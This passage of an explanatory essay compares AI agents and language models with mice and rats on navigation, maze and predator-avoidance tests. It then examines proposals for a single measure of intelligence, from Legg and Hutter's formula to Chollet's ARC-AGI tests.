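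Some of the agents' failures resembled problems familiar to animal trainers. In one task, the agent had to press a button to release food. PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, never learned to do this when it started at random places in the arena. Dreamer-v3 did learn, and it learned better when the researchers first put it in front of the button and then moved it back in stages, much as trainers often teach rats to press levers.

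### Language models in the arena

The first language models to take these tests were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave them the same 40 tasks that children had played, three times each. The models couldn't press arrow keys, so they wrote short commands such as "Go(10)" or "Turn(-90)". The program carried out the commands and sent back one new picture.

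The models could often find food in the open and choose between rewards, but they rarely succeeded on the harder levels. The children did clearly better. Showing the models a worked example made no notable difference.

This way of steering probably caused some of the failures. A model that turned 180 degrees saw nothing until the turn was over, so it could miss food 90 degrees to its right. Objects in the arena have momentum, and models often rolled slightly past the food and had to come back. The models could write only 30 sets of commands per trial, a limit set to keep costs down, while the children could act continuously until time ran out. The children could also learn from one task to the next, but the models started every task with no memory of the others.

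Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the ball may have been harder than the reasoning the tasks were meant to test. These models are also more than two years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Mice and a robot predator

None of these experiments included an animal. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with eight real mice that had to cross a hexagonal arena to get water while a robot chased them. The arena had obstacles to hide behind. If the robot got within 27.5 centimetres of a mouse, it blew air at the mouse, which mice dislike. The robot went to the last place where it had seen the mouse, or to a random hidden place if it had lost sight of the mouse.

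The researchers then built a simulation of the arena for a learning agent. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 when the simulated robot caught it. It moved at speeds based on the mice's average and detected the robot only when the robot was in view. It used an algorithm called TDMPC-2, which learns a world model, roughly the kind LeCun recommends, and uses it to plan.

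The mice reached the water without being caught in 86 per cent of runs, and the agent reached its goal in about 80 per cent. But they did it very differently:

| | Mice | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 86% | about 80% |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Paths that mostly followed walls | about 70% | 0% |
| Behaviour at the entrance | often waited | set off directly |

The places the mice and the agent visited overlapped by only 20.9 per cent. The mice avoided the robot after one blast of air, while the agent typically needed several.

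Han and colleagues conclude that the agent lacks an instinct for self-preservation. The reward explains much of this, though. Agents of this kind usually value a reward less the longer it takes to arrive. Suppose that each step of delay reduces a reward or penalty by 1 per cent, that an agent going straight for the goal succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and that one waiting 20 steps first succeeds 86 per cent of the time. If every failure is a capture, the values are

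going directly: 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60

waiting first: 0.99^20 × (0.86 − 0.14) = 0.59.

With these invented delays, the agent should go directly, even though the robot will catch it more often. A mouse doesn't know that the robot can only blow air, and its ancestors usually died if they were caught even once.

The researchers' changes to the agent support this explanation. They multiplied the penalties in its memory by 200 during training and made it avoid actions whose results it was unsure of. The overlap with the mice rose to 86.1 per cent. The agent could evidently behave cautiously once caution was to its advantage. The original 20.9 per cent therefore reflects a difference in priorities at least as much as a difference in ability.

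The speed at which the mice learned is harder to explain away. But Han and colleagues point out that the mice had lived for months before the experiment and had inherited a readiness to avoid things that chase them, while the agent started with an untrained network. They also put a language model in control of the simulated mouse, to test whether training on so much human writing would make it more careful. The language model took risks much as the learning agent did.

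### Mouse vs. AI

The Mouse vs. AI competition of 2025 came closer to giving animals and machines the same task. In *Mouse vs. AI*, Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025) built a virtual landscape of trees, shrubs and grass, in which the subject has five seconds to reach a grey object. The object is fairly hard to see because it is about as bright as its surroundings. The test then adds fog or other disturbances to the picture. On the competition's website, Mouse vs AI, the organisers invited entrants to build an agent that could outcompete a mouse.

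The mice ran on a foam ball floating on air, with their heads held still in front of three screens. Turning the ball moved them through the landscape, and they earned a few drops of water for each success. In training, they first received water at random moments with no object present. Then the object appeared straight ahead, first nearby and later further away, and finally off to one side. A mouse took about 13 sessions to become an expert, which the researchers defined as succeeding in 70 per cent of trials at the full distance. The comparison used the scores of three expert mice.

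The agents received a small grey picture and controlled their speed and direction. Entrants could train them in clear conditions and in fog, but not with the three disturbances the organisers kept secret. The final score was the mean of an agent's average success rate and its success rate in its worst condition, so an agent could not make up for failing in one condition by being nearly perfect in the others.

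Before the competition, Schneider and colleagues reported that mice coped well with disturbances that often defeated the researchers' own simple agents. Competition entrants did much better than those agents. The winner, described in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026), scored 95.4 per cent. The organisers' score combines the average success rate, which was 96.8 per cent for this agent, with the success rate in the worst condition, which was 94 per cent. The agent's network used only two layers to process the picture. A 24-layer network scored 66 per cent, apparently because it had learned too many details of the training pictures.

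This agent very likely reached the object more often than the mice did. The 70 per cent threshold for expert mice is a minimum, not their average in the test, but a mouse would have to score far above it to match the agent's 95 per cent. This doesn't show that the agent sees better than a mouse, because its picture was about 2.4 times as sharp as a mouse's eyesight. Tiredness or lack of thirst also never slowed the agent down, whereas the mice slowed down after 15 to 25 minutes because they had drunk enough.

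A second part of the competition tested how closely each network's processing of images resembled a mouse's. The organisers showed each network what the mice had seen of the landscape and measured how well the network's activity predicted the activity of neurons in the mice's brains. Pham and colleagues won this part too, but with a different network, which had 16 layers and more than ten times as many parameters as the one that did best at the task.

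### Nine rodent tests in text

Language models have since taken text versions of a wider range of animal tests. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine standard experiments on rats and mice into maps made of typed characters, with # signs for walls and an arrow showing where the model is and which way it faces. The rodent references in this table are Bugaud's estimates of how often a trained animal succeeds.

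| Test | What the subject has to do | Rodent reference |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Swim to a hidden platform | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the escape hole among false ones | 80% |
| Star maze | Take the right corridor to the goal | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the arm with the reward | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Empty the four arms with food without going back | 70% |
| Delayed non-match to sample | After a delay, choose the option it did not just see | 80% |
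| Operant chamber | Press the lever that gives a reward | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Cross to the other side on a warning, before a shock | 70% |
| Place preference | Spend more time where it got a reward | 75% |

Bugaud gives a model the same instructions for all nine tests. They cover how to move and include general advice, such as keeping track of positions and changing plans after a penalty, but they don't state the goal. On each turn, the model receives the map and a record of its last five turns, then chooses up to eight moves. It can also write itself up to 500 characters of notes. Rewards and penalties are given as numbers, so the model has to work out, for instance, that a warning in the shuttle box means it should cross to the other side.

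Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.7 per cent overall, compared with an average of 78.9 per cent for the rodent references. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 82.2 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.1 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below the rodents, at 75.6 and 70 per cent. The best of the smaller models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 68 per cent. An agent that moved at random scored 38 per cent, which means that much of the score can be earned without intelligence.

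The radial maze separated the models most clearly. The downloadable models succeeded in at most 10 per cent of trials, but Opus 4.6 succeeded in 90 per cent and Opus 4.7 in all of them. Bugaud concludes that models of this type do not inherently have difficulty remembering which arms they have visited, since the better ones overcame it with the same instructions and space for notes.

In the shuttle box, the ranking was almost reversed. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, another downloadable model, avoided the shock 95 per cent of the time, while most of the leading models managed only 10 to 40 per cent. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scored 100 per cent here and zero in every maze. Bugaud suspects that the leading models are too cautious at the start, when it isn't yet clear what the rewards mean, and so learn too slowly to succeed within 50 steps. Giving them more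 steps would be an easy way to test this explanation.

### Did the model beat the rats?

The reference scores come from published learning curves for rats and mice, not from animals that took Bugaud's version of the tests. The original researchers often measured something other than success, such as the length of an animal's path to the platform, so Bugaud estimated how many trials would have counted as successes. Bugaud describes the results as order-of-magnitude reference points. The 70 per cent for the shuttle box comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, compared with about 53 per cent for rats that hadn't.

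In the real Morris water maze, the platform is hidden under the water, so the rat has to remember where it is relative to landmarks in the room. In the text version, the platform is a symbol on the map. The model still has to discover that reaching this symbol brings a reward, but after that it only needs to read the map. Bugaud tested a program that finds the shortest route to any visible goal, and it succeeded every time without learning anything. The text version of the star maze also shows a goal that was hidden from the animals.

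In the rodent reference for the radial maze, a trial counts as a success only if the animal collects all the food with no repeat visits, while the text version has no explicit penalty for going back. Opus 4.7's perfect score also comes from only ten trials, which makes it statistically compatible with a true success rate of 72 per cent, barely above the rodent reference.

Differences in training complicate the comparison further. The rodent references come from animals that had trained for several sessions, or 30 in one case, whereas the models took each test without earlier sessions, which favours the rodents. But the models had presumably read many descriptions of rats in mazes, which could help them.

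### Keeping the best of three scores

Bugaud showed every model each test in three ways: a map from above, the part of the map around the model, and a rough first-person view drawn with text characters. The overall score is the average of the model's best results on each test. Using only the best results raises the score even if the model is equally capable with all three views.

Suppose that a model has a true success rate of 75 per cent in every view, which would put it below the rodents. The leading models mostly took ten trials per view. By chance, this model will get 9 or 10 right in about 24 per cent of sets of ten. With three sets to choose from, the probability that at least one is that good is 1 − 0.756³, or about 57 per cent. If F(k) is the probability of k or fewer successes in one set, the expected best score is

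(1 − F(0)³) + (1 − F(1)³) + … + (1 − F(9)³) = 8.6 out of 10.

The model would therefore score about 86 per cent on average, almost exactly what Opus 4.7 scored. Averaging over nine tests doesn't remove the error, because keeping the best view raises the score on every test.

The error also depends on the number of trials. The downloadable models typically took 50 trials per view, so luck affects their scores less, and a model with the same true rate of 75 per cent would score about 80. Some of the gap between the two groups of models may come from this difference in trials. According to Bugaud, using only the map from above lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Opus 4.7 between 72 and 82 per cent, so it might score above or below the rodents.

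The gap between the best downloadable model and Opus 4.7 in the radial maze is 90 points, which is too large to be explained by luck. Luck also can't explain the low scores in the shuttle box, because those are already the best of three.

A better way to let a model use the view that suits it would be to try all three views on practice trials, pick the best, and then count only new trials in that view. This would be a form of elicitation, which means trying to draw out a system's best performance. Animal researchers do the same when they train a mouse in stages or make sure it is thirsty before a test.

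### How the interface changes the score

A model takes a test through an interface, or harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and input format. When Bugaud varied parts of this interface for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model's overall score ranged from 20 to 57 per cent. It scored 57 per cent when it saw only its last turn and 26.7 per cent when it saw its last ten. It did worst when it had to choose 16 moves at once without seeing where they led. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its score from 46.7 to 31.9 per cent.

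But the range of scores, from 20 to 57 per cent, is partly noise. Bugaud ran what appear to be the same standard settings four times, once in each comparison, and the scores were 31.1, 41.5, 45.9 and 46.7 per cent. If the same settings can produce scores more than 15 points apart, the separate effects of memory and reasoning are uncertain. Chance alone is still unlikely to have produced the whole range.

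This makes "the model's score" a misleading phrase. Bugaud attributes the results to a model together with its interface, which seems right. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds that a system's training history, safety training and access to tools can all change what abilities it seems to have. Rats also do better in some apparatus than in others, but an experimenter can change how much a model remembers by editing a settings file, which isn't possible with a rat.

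A language model can also fail a test because of how it reads text, which may have little to do with the ability being tested. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) give the example of arithmetic in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*. Before a model processes a text, software divides it into tokens, common strings of characters that the model treats as single units. "100" may be one token and "99" another. A model asked to add 100100100 and 999999 doesn't receive separate digits lined up in columns, as a person would see them, so it easily mismatches the digits. Models do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

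Voudouris and colleagues compare this to the dogs that seemed unable to keep track of a hidden toy because its moving container distracted them. In both cases, the format of the test hid an ability. Tokenization might cause similar trouble in a maze made of characters, because a row of eight # signs can become one token or several, and the model has to work out how the rows line up. Putting a space between the characters could test this.

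### Making the comparison fair

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that a difference in performance shows a difference in competence only if humans and machines face similar limits. For example, image classifiers can confidently name patterns that look meaningless to people. This doesn't necessarily mean that they see in a completely different way, because a classifier has to choose a name from a fixed list, while people can call the pattern meaningless. When researchers gave people a choice of names, people picked the classifier's name far more often than chance.

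Firestone's idea would help with the rodent tests too. A rat never sees its maze from above, so a researcher could show the model only the part of the map around it, as one of Bugaud's three views already does. In the water maze, the researcher could leave the platform off the map until the model reaches it. It would also help to give rats a simpler task, such as choosing between symbols on a touchscreen, and to give the models the same symbols and rewards.

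Matching experience is much harder. A mouse enters the arena with what it inherited through evolution and a lifetime of experience, while a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text, and there is no obvious way to measure one against the other. Researchers can at least report how much practice the animal and the machine each had on the task itself, and compare how quickly they improve as well as their final performance.

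Researchers can also use tests that are new to both animals and machines. This helps avoid contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include a test's questions or answers, or something very close to them. Bugaud's tests are modelled on famous experiments, and the code is public, so future models may well train on it. Researchers could change the rule in a familiar apparatus, for instance by putting food only in the radial-maze arms that the subject has already visited, as in one of the experiments with dogs. A model that had only read about radial mazes would keep going to new arms, while one that learned from its rewards would change its behaviour. Rats also find this version harder, so a model's results should be compared only with those of rats tested on the same version.

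The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls another source of unfairness anthropofabulation: judging other minds by an exaggerated picture of our own. People make silly mistakes, forget things and follow habits, but someone trying to show that an animal or machine lacks an ability may require it to perform without these failings. Buckner has applied this argument to animals and neural networks. For instance, critics often say that a network needs far more examples than a child to recognise an object, but they may count a toy as one example for the child, who has looked at it from hundreds of angles.

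People can idealise rats in the same way. An expert mouse in the virtual landscape may fail to reach the object in 30 per cent of trials, and nobody concludes from this that mice can't see. Rats without exercise fail to avoid the shock nearly half the time. If a robot made as many mistakes, many people would say that it didn't understand the task. A claim that a machine has reached rat level should be based on a comparison of its scores with those of actual rats, including the low scores.

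A machine can match an animal's score while solving the task in a different way. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 language models text versions of 13 tests made for people. In one of these, the n-back task, the subject sees a series of items and has to say whether each matches the one a set number of places earlier. People make extra mistakes on lures, which match an item in a nearby position but not the right one. The models did too, but they also made far more false alarms than people on items that matched nothing. An average score, or even a familiar pattern of mistakes, might therefore hide an important difference. In a rodent test, researchers should look at which maze arms the model revisits and how its mistakes change with delay, as well as how often it succeeds.

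### Are machines still below rat level?

The claim that machines are below rat level on every animal test is no longer defensible. Small agents can cross an arena about as successfully as mice, and they probably find a grey object in fog more reliably than mice do. The best language models seem to remember which arms of a text maze they have visited at least about as well as Bugaud estimates rats would, although most of them are surprisingly bad at avoiding shocks. These results don't establish that machines are above rat level, especially since rats have not been given the text tests.

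The two kinds of success also come from different systems. The winner of Mouse vs. AI can do only one task, and it needed a great deal of practice to learn it. A single language model can attempt all nine rodent tests without extra training, but it moves by writing words and never has to recognise a wall in bad light. A mouse uses one brain to find the object, avoid predators, learn its way around a maze and control its legs.

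Animal-AI, Mouse vs. AI and CheeseBench don't test LeCun's claim that no robot understands the physical world nearly as well as a rat, because they all tested software in simulated worlds, which leave out physical problems such as slipping wheels. The only robot in the mouse experiments was the predator. A tracking system located it and the mouse 90 times a second, and the researchers' software planned its route. Even with this help for the robot, the mouse got its water in most runs.

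Tests designed for robots usually have no animal scores. The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, for example, ranks programs that control a simulated robot doing household tasks. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* gives partial credit for each part of the goal that the robot achieves. If a task requires the robot to put four cups in a cupboard and it puts away three, it scores 75 per cent. This is a sensible way to measure progress, but like LeCun's dishwasher example, it can't show whether a robot is below the level of a rat or a dog.

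A more direct test would put a small robot in the mice's place in the hexagonal arena. The robot would have to use its own cameras to find the goal and avoid the same predator among rearranged obstacles, and mice would run the same course for comparison. The simulated agent's success rate of about 80 per cent would be a useful baseline. If the robot did much worse, the researchers would know that the simulation had left out much of what makes the task hard for a machine with a body.

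## Could a single number measure every kind of mind?

A model's average score on the nine rodent tests depends on which nine tests Bugaud chose. One way to avoid choosing is to include every possible task. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described a theoretical way to do this. They started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

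An agent, in their sense, is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. A rat in a maze fits this description, with food as the reward, and so does a chess program. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

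### Legg and Hutter's formula

The universal intelligence of an agent is a weighted sum of its results in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
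| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of environment μ, and it halves with every extra bit of program length. The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Most people never consider it. Expecting simple patterns helps them on the test, and it should also help an agent do well on Legg and Hutter's measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across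 many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The formula puts some simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A basic program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher than Deep Blue, since it can learn a little in almost any environment. But it would do badly in an environment modelled on a playground slide, where the agent can rest at the bottom for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then get a larger one on the way down. A program that looks two steps ahead will climb, so it scores higher still.

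Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank on this scale. They suggest that humans might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the human senses.

### Why nobody can compute the score

The length of any program that describes the environment is an upper bound on K. Showing that no shorter program describes it is harder. Running all the shorter programs may not settle the question, because some would run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

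No cleverer program can calculate K for every string of symbols either. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. Someone could then write a slightly longer program that goes through all possible strings, uses the first program to find one whose K is above a million, and prints it. But a string with that K can't be printed by any program shorter than a million bits, so this is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for a program of any length if the target is large enough.

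Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition rather than a practical test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but statisticians can check for many. Similarly, a tester could estimate the total by running an agent in a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness took up this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and acknowledged that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

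### Changing the reference machine

The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose that there are only two environments, a maze game and a smell game, and that the reference machine has a built-in instruction for drawing mazes. The maze game might then need a program of only 3 bits and the smell game one of 5. Two invented agents get these expected rewards:

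| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Smell game | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Their scores are

A: 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.116

B: 0.5/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.091,

so agent A is more intelligent. Another reference machine might have a built-in instruction for smells instead, which would swap the two values of K. The scores would then be

A: 0.9/32 + 0.1/8 = 0.041

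B: 0.5/32 + 0.9/8 = 0.128,

and agent B would be more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They point out that switching machines can change K only by a limited amount, because a program written for one machine will run on another with a translator added. The translator's length hardly matters for a long program, but it matters much more in the sum, where two extra bits reduce an environment's weight to a quarter and 100 extra bits divide it by about 10^30. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

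Hutter himself later helped to show how large the effect can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other leads to no reward. They construct a weighting that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. Any strategy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

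Excluding such strange machines, which Leike and Hutter acknowledge are unnatural, would require a definition of a natural machine, and they describe an earlier, failed attempt to find one. Until someone finds such a definition, anyone using the formula must still choose how much weight to give each task, as with the animal tests.

### A test that any agent could take

José Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on the Animal-AI Environment, and David Dowe of Monash University tried to turn this idea into a real test in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). They wanted it to measure any person, animal, machine or even extraterrestrial, however slow or clever. The tester could stop at any time and still get a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran.

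They first had to fix several problems with Legg and Hutter's definition. One is that the simplest environments have nearly all the weight. By their estimate, about 16 environments would have 95 per cent of it. They doubt that an agent that solves every environment with a complexity of up to 20 bits, and none beyond that, is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well in all environments. Yet the first agent would score above 0.999999 if the environments at each level of complexity together had half the weight of those at the level before. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a similar objection: almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

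A long program also doesn't guarantee a hard problem. An environment may contain a difficult puzzle that an agent reaches only through one exact sequence of actions. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, an agent acting at random has about one chance in a million of finding the puzzle. Other environments give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they can't distinguish between agents.

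Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require that an agent always be able to affect its later rewards. They replace K with a computable quantity that combines a program's length with its running time. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the environments are balanced so that a random agent should average zero. Their test also adapts its difficulty to the agent, so they don't have to decide in advance how much time to spend on simple problems.

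A universal test still needs a suitable interface for each subject. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost his ability to speak and so would have done badly on a conventional test for reasons unrelated to his intelligence. An ape could receive a banana whenever the formal reward is positive, but its score would still depend on contextual variables such as hunger and eyesight, even if the test problems were defined mathematically.

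### Twenty people and a simple program

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reported the first trial, which gave the same problems to 20 students and staff from a university department and to a program using Q-learning. In this standard method, a program keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates it after every move.

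Each of the seven environments was a network of three to nine squares. Two symbols, called Good and Evil, moved from square to square in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards behind and Evil left negative ones, but the player didn't know which was which. To do well, a player had to work out which symbol to follow and predict where it would go. The smallest environment allowed 20 moves and the largest 80.

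People earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both did worse when the pattern of movement was more complex. The researchers estimated difficulty from this complexity, which they approximated by compressing a record of the pattern. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning, so the estimate predicted performance to some extent.

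Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent and that their test was probably not general enough. Good and Evil repeated their moves and never responded to the player. The researchers had also chosen the program's settings by trying 400 combinations on similar problems. A longer test might not have helped, because people found some of the hardest patterns very difficult, while Q-learning improves with many repetitions.

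It is reasonable to check a new test on clear cases, since a thermometer that gives ice and boiling water the same reading is broken. Rejecting a test because Q-learning did well may still seem unfair, as it would be to reject the neuron count for putting pilot whales above people. But *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis on the project, lists such a check among its own aims, asking whether differences in scores match the expected differences. The trial failed this check. A test that can't separate people from Q-learning is of little use for comparing a rat with a dog, where the answer is much less clear.

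*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier test, the C-test, which asks for the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j. People's scores on it correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. Other researchers then showed that fairly simple programs could also do reasonably well on IQ problems, although those programs could do little else. A test that compares people well with each other can therefore be useless for comparing people with machines.

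### Chollet's alternative

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns. A program can become excellent at chess because its designers gave it a great deal of chess knowledge or because it played millions of games, and neither says much about how it would handle an unfamiliar problem. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account prior knowledge and experience. In a much simplified form,

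efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over a stated range of tasks. Generalising is difficult when the situations in the test differ greatly from those the system has already met. If two robots start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill in a new maze, one after ten runs and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

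Legg and Hutter had argued against including efficiency in the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they wrote, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against rewarding a system for using less brain tissue or computing power, but it is weaker against Chollet, whose main concern is how much a system needs to know or practise. Legg and Hutter's own measure also favours fast learners, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way.

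A harder problem for Chollet is measuring the denominator. The comparison of mice with language models had the same problem, because inherited knowledge and training text have no common unit. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

### From coloured grids to ARC-AGI-3

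Chollet's practical solution was ARC-AGI, a test made up of puzzles that need little prior knowledge. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the second version was a response to systems that had beaten the first by using enormous amounts of computation. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the second version's private puzzles.

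The first version no longer separates the leading models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model scored 97.5 per cent on it. However, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

The third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), tests a system in small interactive environments it has never seen. The score depends on action efficiency, which is the number of moves the system needs to solve an environment on first contact, compared with people who are also new to it. Fewer moves earn a higher score. To beat the test, a system must be at least as efficient as people on average across all the private environments.

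Counting moves makes it easier to compare people with machines, but it leaves out much of what Chollet wanted in the denominator. A model can calculate for an hour between moves without losing points. If its developers have trained it on thousands of similar games, that practice doesn't count either, although it belongs in the denominator. Keeping the environments secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising that type of problem. For this reason, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

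### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the ARC Prize Foundation put the highest score among leading models at 0.5 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation later reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on 24 July.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. Both scores are from 3 September, so the 37-point gap can't be a sign of progress.

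The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing Astra with another company's model, because both can take the test through the same harness. The 99.9 per cent score is more informative about what Astra can do with good support. That support is an adjustment similar to the extra pecks that helped pigeons learn the matching rule. But if engineers had to discover which help this test requires, some of the efficiency should be credited to them.

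OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that its score has almost no room to improve. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as the ability to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. This caution is reasonable, since a perfect score would show only that a model can learn this type of game in about as few moves as people. The test would also be a poor measure of a rat's intelligence, because the symbols on the screen would mean nothing to the rat and it would fail before its efficiency could be measured.

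### The case for strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think the search for one scale is a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw the opposite conclusion, because they see no non-arbitrary way to list all the goals and environments and decide how much each should count. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 and another, about equally plausible, a very different number.

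They take vision as an example. Recognising objects in a cluttered room requires very complex processing, so leaving it out of general intelligence would exclude a large part of what human brains do. But it isn't clear that this ability belongs on the same scale as solving word puzzles. If success at one is a poor predictor of success at the other, adding the two scores together loses most of the information.

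Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". Dog intelligence is fairly familiar and octopus intelligence is less so, but both animals have to find food and mates. AI systems have a different structure and history, and people choose their goals for them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect these systems to be far better than people at some things and worse at others, and to make surprising mistakes even in areas where they excel.

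Chilson and Schwitzgebel's best example is an image classifier that correctly names thousands of pictures but fails when someone changes one in a way no person would notice. They cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. The error is then more like an optical illusion. Critics have treated such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing, but nobody concludes from optical illusions that people lack general intelligence.

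This argument counts against ranking an AI system below a dog because it fails to load a dishwasher, or above one because it passes the bar exam. Its weakness is that someone could use it to dismiss every failure as "strange" and never admit that a system lacks an ability, much as Macphail's supporters could always suggest another contextual variable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that a few odd failures don't by themselves prove a general lack of intelligence. A system that failed at many kinds of physical tasks, even with suitable interfaces and enough practice, would still be bad at physical tasks.

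### What can be said for a single number

The best reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that arbitrary weights often don't affect the order of the agents. Suppose a third agent, C, scores 0.95 in both the maze game and the smell game. It beats agents A and B with either reference machine, and with any other positive weights. Legg and Hutter likewise report that natural choices of reference machine didn't much change the order of their simple agents. When models that do well on one test usually do well on others, an assumption behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number can be a useful summary even if nobody can prove its weights are correct.

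But this reply doesn't work for the set of all possible environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. For any agent, one can invent an environment that rewards its choices and punishes every agent that departs from them. One agent can therefore outperform another in this way only within a limited set of environments, which someone has to choose.

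There is nothing wrong with choosing weights if the purpose is clear. Statisticians who calculate inflation combine the prices of things as different as bread and rent, weighting each by how much households spend on it. The result is useful, although it doesn't fit every household. Similarly, a farmer deciding whether a dog or a robot should guard the sheep could give the most weight to noticing wolves at night and some to crossing mud and leaving the lambs alone. This would give each candidate a single score and produce a sensible ranking. A farmer who wanted to clear mice out of a barn would need different weights, which might reverse the ranking.

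## Which separate abilities would have to be measured?

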